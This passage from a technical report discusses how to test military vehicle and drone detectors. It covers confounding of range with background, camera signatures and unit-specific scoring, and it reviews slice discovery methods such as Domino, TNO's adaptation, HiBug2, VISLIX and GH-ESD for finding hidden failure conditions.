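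The backgrounds also repeat. The footage from 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 km shows the same view of the valley, while 2 km and 2.5 km each have their own. If each of these six ranges supplies the same number of images, the three views make up 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 of the images, and the effective number of backgrounds is 2.

*YOLOatr* trained its detector, and the standard YOLOv5s it builds on, with four vehicle types at ranges of 1 to 2.5 km. The scores are mAP@0.5:

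| Test range | YOLOv5s | YOLOatr |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 km, as in training | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| 3.0 km | 26.3% | 37.7% |

At 3 km, YOLOatr's recall was 44% and its precision 51%. The T-72 had the highest AP, at 62.2%, and the pickup truck the lowest, at 16.3%. In a comparison with earlier work, the paper also reports 85.5% for YOLOatr when trained at 1 to 2 km and tested at 2.5 to 3.5 km. That is hard to reconcile with 37.7% at 3 km, but the two tests may have used different rules. (For YOLOv5s, the paper's text gives 27.1% instead of 26.3%.)

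Smaller targets can't explain most of the 62-point drop. Poster and colleagues measured an average vehicle width of 22.9 pixels at 2.5 km and 19.2 at 3 km, a reduction of only 16%. The view of the valley also changes between those two ranges. The 99.6% is probably too high, because the Army made one short video for each vehicle, range and time of day, so the test images at familiar ranges must come from the same videos as the training images.

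Poster and colleagues tested the influence of the background more directly. They trained several detectors at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 km and tested them at the ranges in between. YOLOv5s, one of the two best overall, had these scores:

| Unseen range | Average vehicle width | View of the valley in training? | mAP@0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 km | 39.6 pixels | Not stated | 96.6% |
| 2.5 km | 22.9 pixels | No | 44.8% |
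| 3.5 km | 17.0 pixels | Yes | 77.2% |
| 4.5 km | 12.6 pixels | Yes | 19.4% |

The detector did far better at 3.5 km than at 2.5 km, although the vehicles appeared smaller. This is most likely because the training footage from 3 km and 4 km showed a similar view. At 4.5 km, where vehicles averaged about 13 by 5 pixels, a familiar view was no longer enough for good detection. The same detector scored between 75.7% and 100% on new frames from the training videos, so testing only on those frames would have revealed little of the problem.

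The researchers also copied a vehicle that YOLOv5s had found and pasted copies of it elsewhere in the same image. YOLOv5s missed most of the copies until the pasted patch included a 100-by-100-pixel area of the original ground. Another detector, which bases each prediction on a 49-by-49-pixel window, found nearly all the copies. This suggests that the pasting was not the main reason YOLOv5s missed them, though the published example covers only one image.

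A test of range should therefore separate the effect of distance from the effect of place. The tester can use the same vehicles and camera to film a familiar view at a new distance and a new view at a familiar distance.

*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* held out viewing directions instead. A small YOLOv8 model trained on front and rear views of the Army's vehicles at night scored 90.0% mAP@0.5 on side views. Adding computer-generated images that included side views raised the score to 94.6%, and editing the 3D vehicle models to reduce specific confusions raised it to 96.1%. A new viewing direction seems to reduce accuracy much less than a new range or background here. But the camera, its height and the valley stayed the same, and the study used only ranges of 1 to 2 km, so this result doesn't contradict the Air Force's experience with overhead views.

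### Predicting the source from the image

Testers can also train a small classifier to identify the camera or drone from image patches that contain no target. They should test it on places it hasn't seen, since it could otherwise rely on recognising the landscape. If it succeeds, the source leaves a recognisable signature, such as a watermark, a noise pattern or a characteristic contrast adjustment. If three sources supply 80%, 10% and 10% of the images, a classifier that always names the largest source is right 80% of the time, so testers should average accuracy over the three sources, which reduces that classifier's score to 33%, the same as random guessing.

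The detector could use a recognisable signature as a shortcut, but the signature's presence doesn't prove that it does. The risk is greatest when one source supplied nearly all the examples of a class. The classifier's failure to find a signature is weaker evidence than its success would be, because a better classifier might still find one.

Testers can check whether the detector reacts to the signature by giving drone B's images drone A's contrast settings or overlays and running the detector again. Lenhard and colleagues found signs of such reactions in individual frames. On-screen characters set off false drone detections in CST, and in one FLIR sequence the detector lost a drone just after the contrast changed abruptly, although the drone stayed visible. These examples don't show how often such errors happen.

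### When a unit flies only one drone

A unit that flies one type of drone needs only that drone's score, as long as the camera, its software and the flight profile stay the same. An equal-weight average would mislead the unit by including cameras it doesn't own. It should use recall and the false-alarm rate on its own drone's footage, even if that footage makes up only a tenth of the test set.

The camera, the image conversion and the filming height can each change while the drone keeps its name. A manufacturer may switch to another camera when parts run short. A software update may alter the conversion to 8 bits, and *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which that conversion materially affected detection. Enemy air defences may force the drone to film from 450 m instead of 150 m, which shrinks a vehicle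 from 48 pixels to 16. After any of these changes, the old score comes from a different system than the one the unit now flies.

The unit can check a software update without new flights if it has stored some clips as raw sensor data. It processes each clip with the old and new software, runs the detector on both outputs, and compares the results as matched pairs. Ordinary 8-bit recordings won't work because the original signal generally can't be recovered from them.

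A new camera requires new footage, though retraining may not take much. Liiv and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on 100 real thermal images after training them on 20,000 synthetic ones, and they conclude that even small amounts of real imagery improve accuracy substantially. Testing requires more data, about 200 independent targets per camera for a unit to detect a drop in recall from 90% to 80%.

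## Finding weak conditions that nobody labelled

Testing one condition at a time reveals failures only in conditions that someone thought to record. Suppose a tester splits the results by sensor, visibility and terrain, and in every slice one tank in ten carries an improvised cage against drones. The model finds 95% of the tanks without a cage and 30% of those with one. Recall is then 88.5% in every slice, so comparing slices doesn't reveal the problem. To find it, the tester has to search the images by eye or with software. The software method, called slice discovery, automatically searches for groups of similar images on which a model does badly.

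### Hidden stratification in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) described this problem in medicine in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets of the data that can affect a model's performance. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets and compared three ways of finding such subsets.

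In the first, schema completion, an expert lists the subclasses in advance and labels the test set with them. This showed that a model that found 98.1% of all hip fractures found only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The condition tests in the earlier sections work the same way, so they also miss any subclass the expert leaves out.

In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist audited a model that detects collapsed lungs and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did best on patients doctors had already treated. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with a collapsed lung above a random one without, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure of 0.87 hid the difference, partly because 80% of the cases had drains. A military detector could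 fail in a similar way if it learned to find tanks by the smoke from those already hit.

An auditor also has to look at the model's successes. If 60% of the missed tanks are on roads, that suggests a weakness only if fewer than 60% of all the tanks are on roads.

In the third way, algorithmic measurement, software does the first search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering, which sorts images into a chosen number of groups by the features that the model computes. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the cluster with more errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with fewer errors, so anyone comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The method worked less well on a set of bone X-rays. Metal implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, although the model performed unusually well on images with implants.

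### Larger gaps than recorded labels reveal

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) first checked whether slice discovery could find a failure they had planted. They added two kinds of mark to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, and made both more common on diseased images in the training data. Comparing accuracy on images with and without the lines missed the much larger gap caused by the tag. Slice discovery, without labels for either mark, found groups whose accuracy reflected that hidden gap. A military tester could check a slice discovery tool the same way, by adding a watermark to most of the training images of tanks.

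The search used a simplified version of *Domino* (2022), which looks for groups of images that a domain expert would recognise and on which the model does worse than on the rest. On unaltered X-rays, it found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Grouping the images by recorded labels such as age and sex revealed no group that weak.

In a follow-up by the same team, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used 22,281 X-rays to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered groups, and from 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded labels. The discovered groups had more to do with how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side, than with who the patient was. Some differences remained unexplained. For example, accuracy differed by 6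 points between two groups of side views with similar recorded characteristics.

The lowest scores are less informative than they look, because the search groups images by the model's predictions as well as by their content. In the group with 61% accuracy, the model called nearly every heart enlarged. It classified 98% of the enlarged hearts correctly but only 2% of the normal ones, so its accuracy matched the share of enlarged hearts in the group. The 2025 study's most striking result, a group of 738 skin lesions with 5% accuracy, must be similar. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were harmless lesions that the model called malignant. With a detector, the equivalent would be a group of doubtful boxes with low precision. Such a group shows that the model makes errors, but it doesn't identify a condition that causes them.

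### The TNO method step by step

*Beyond Benchmarks*, the TNO study from September 2026, adapted *Domino* for military use. Its method has five steps:

1. The classifier under test runs on a set of images, and the testers record which ones it gets right.
2. A vision-language model converts each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar numbers.
3. The software averages the embeddings of each class and subtracts that average from every image in the class.
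4. It compresses what is left to ten numbers per image and looks for dense clusters. Images that fit no cluster stay unassigned.
5. The testers calculate accuracy for each cluster. A language model, GPT-5 mini, looks at ten images from the cluster and describes what they share in five words.

The subtraction in step 3 moves the focus from the object to its surroundings. In a simplified case, an embedding might have only two numbers, one for the vehicle and one for the ground:

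| Image | Embedding | Class average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in snow | (8, 3) | (8, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Tank in a field | (8, 1) | (8, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Truck in snow | (2, 3) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Truck in a field | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, −1) |

Before the subtraction, the tank in snow is closer to the other tank than to the truck in snow. Afterwards, the two snow images are identical and would form a cluster. But if every tank were in snow and every truck in a field, the class averages would be (8, 3) and (2, 1), and every remainder would be (0, 0). The subtraction would remove the snow along with the vehicle. The method therefore needs each class to appear in varied surroundings, which military datasets often lack.

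### Results on dogs

The TNO team first tried the method on 887 photographs of dogs, on which a breed classifier was right 90% of the time. The method found nine clusters, most with a clear theme, such as puppies, dogs on furniture or dogs at a show. Accuracy was between 86% and 96% in eight of them. The ninth had 14 images and an accuracy of 71%, and its description included cluttered backgrounds, blur and varied lighting.

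This cluster is a reasonable lead but weak evidence. The classifier got 10 of the 14 images right, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 45% to 88%. If its true accuracy on such images were 90%, it would get 10 or fewer right about 4% of the time. With nine clusters, the chance that at least one looks this unusual could be as high as a third.

The other 469 images, or 53%, were not in any cluster. The classifier was right on 91% of them, so they contain about 42 errors. That is roughly half of the total, and the clusters don't help explain what caused these errors.

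The method did better on the dog images with simulated effects, grouping all of them into three clusters. One contained snow and rain, another contained motion blur and a blacked-out area, and the third contained black bars. The descriptions mostly fitted, although one included "indoor", which did not consistently match the images. The method grouped mild and severe versions of an effect together, so a cluster's accuracy would average results from very different strengths.

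### Results on vehicles in Ukraine

The military test used the 289 cropped pictures of vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine:

| Cluster | Images | Accuracy | First three descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 44% | Silhouette, color, angle |
| 1 | 34 | 82% | Angle, lighting, color |
| 2 | 50 | 84% | Road, forest, frontal |
| 3 | 26 | 100% | Viewpoint, background, lighting |
| 4 | 61 | 79% | Snow-covered background, armored vehicles, side view |
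| 5 | 15 | 100% | Viewpoint, snow, low contrast |
| None | 46 | 89% | Snowy road, overhead angle, low contrast |

Cluster 0 contains a fifth of the images but half of the errors. Excluding it would raise accuracy from about 78% to 86%, so the method isolated the main failure.

However, cluster 0 consists almost entirely of images from the second video, where accuracy was only 45%, compared with more than 80% for the other two. Scoring each video separately would have exposed the same failure without embeddings or clusters. Testers should first compare accuracy across the information already recorded with the files, such as video, date, camera and source, and then use slice discovery to look for failures that this information doesn't explain.

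The description of cluster 0 also left out the most obvious fault of the second video, its low image quality. Words such as "lighting" and "angle" name a property without giving its value, so a reader can't tell whether the images are dark or bright. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it listed lighting, backgrounds, angle and occlusion among the things to look for.

The vehicle clusters scored 0.83 on the usual statistical measure, the silhouette score, compared with 0.67 for the dog clusters. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are tighter and better separated. But frames from one video look alike, so tight clusters may mean only that the method grouped frames by video. When the team combined the 289 images with two other military sets, for a total of 2,197, most of the 22 resulting clusters contained images from only one of the three sets.

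The researchers suggest subtracting each video's average instead of the class average. This might reveal differences within a video, such as vehicles partly behind trees. It would also remove whatever affects a whole video equally, probably including the poor quality that caused the failure in this case. Testers who try it should still score each video separately.

Because every picture was a crop with a vehicle already in it, these results concern classification, not detection.

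### Why a cluster needs a fresh test

Low image quality is a plausible cause of the errors in the second video, but the vehicle types, distances and camera angles may have differed too. A tester could isolate the effect of image quality by degrading the other two videos to the same quality and running the classifier on both versions. If accuracy falls from above 80% to near 45%, poor quality alone is enough to explain the failure. If accuracy hardly changes, the cause is probably something else.

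People who guess where a model is weak without testing the guess on new images will often be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed groups of 20 everyday photographs to 15 computer-science students and asked them to describe where a recognition model was failing. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on separate images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's average for that type of object.

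Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for groups from *Domino*, 49% for groups from another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only *Domino*'s advantage over the random collections was statistically significant. The three students who saw each group agreed on a description for only a quarter of the *Domino* and PlaneSpot groups.

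A clear theme did not make a description more reliable. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. This is probably because the methods look for errors. Suppose a test set has 200 images of tanks beside water, and the model detects the tank in 180 of them. A search that returns the 20 misses produces a group with an obvious theme and no correct detections, even though the model's recall for tanks beside water is 90%.

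TNO's method avoids this problem because its clusters don't depend on whether the classifier was right, but choosing the worst cluster afterwards still exaggerates the weakness. With either method, testers should write down the suspected condition, collect new images that fit it, and then run the model on them.

### Tagging images before slicing them

TNO's approach finds clusters first and describes them afterwards. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) instead describes every image first and then groups images by their descriptions. A language model draws up a list of properties covering the main object, the background and the whole image, then gives each image a tag for every property, such as "background clutter: high". The software scores every combination of up to about three tags that has at least ten examples.

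Testers then know from the start what each slice represents, and they can score any number of models on the same tags. Chen and colleagues compared four detectors on cars and pedestrians in street scenes and found that, on average, the detectors shared 86% of their worst slices. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from the images rather than from any one detector.

The drawback is that the method returns so many slices. For YOLOv8 alone, it reported 4,808 combinations whose average IoU was at least 0.2 below the detector's overall level. Many of these overlap, and some could easily be due to chance. If a detector found 90% of targets under every condition, about 7% of slices with ten independent targets would still show a recall of 70% or less.

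Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly affect a slice's average. That is true of random mistakes, but a tagger may struggle with the same images as the detector. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the targets in 60 bright snow images and 30% in 40 dark ones, with one target in each image. Its recall in snow is 66%. If the tagger recognises snow only in the bright images, the snow slice will have a measured recall of 90%.

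A small set of human-checked labels can help measure such mistakes. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict missing labels from medical images, including patient age and image quality, and used a small labelled sample to correct its confidence. On eye images, most of the improvement came with a labelling budget of 2% to 5%. A military tester with reliable fog records for only a few flights could try the same approach on the rest, although the predicted labels would still be estimates.

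| | Clusters first | Tags first |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions it can find | Any that the embedding reflects, named or not | Only those on the list of tags |
| Main difficulty | Working out what a cluster means | Choosing among thousands of slices |
| Typical mistake | Rediscovering the video or dataset | Repeating the tagger's own errors |

A tester could use both tags and clusters, with the clusters suggesting properties missing from the tag list. The cages in the first example might form a cluster even if nobody had thought to tag them.

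### Searching a detector's errors

A detector can find nine vehicles in an image and miss the tenth, so a search that marks whole images as right or wrong doesn't record which objects were missed. *VISLIX* (2025) instead groups individual boxes, including correct detections, false alarms and missed objects. It combines the embedding of each box with that of an area twice the size, because the cause of an error may lie just outside the box. In one example, a car detector raised a false alarm on three barrels, and the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle sidecar. *VISLIX* then calculates precision and recall for each group.

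*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces tags with whole sentences, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a sentence, and the software keeps the sentence if errors become more common as the fit improves. The team at Apple tested this on about 12,000 civilian images in which experts had defined 21 types of detection error. On average, 73% of the ten objects that the method ranked highest for each type belonged to that type, compared with 63% for *HiBug2*.

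The method also produced fewer slices than *HiBug2*, 102 compared with 3,666. About 74% of its slices were relevant to one of the experts' error types, compared with 36% for *HiBug2*. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro both helped to write the sentences and judged their relevance, so its judgements may be biased towards its own wording.

The evidence is weaker that the method finds conditions nobody would have thought of. Sentences that the language model wrote from a description of the task alone scored 62%, while those based on patterns in the images scored 21%. Most of the success therefore came from difficulties that are fairly easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues also removed all errors outside the experts' types from the benchmark, so a method got no credit for discovering a type that the experts had missed. *CB-SLICE* (2026) likewise scores slice discovery methods by how well they recover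 slices that researchers already know.

A search can confirm a weakness only if the test set has enough images of the relevant condition. One of the sentences described a possible weakness in detecting cars mostly hidden by trees, but the images contained too few such cars to test it. A military tester who gets a result like that has reason to film more vehicles under trees.
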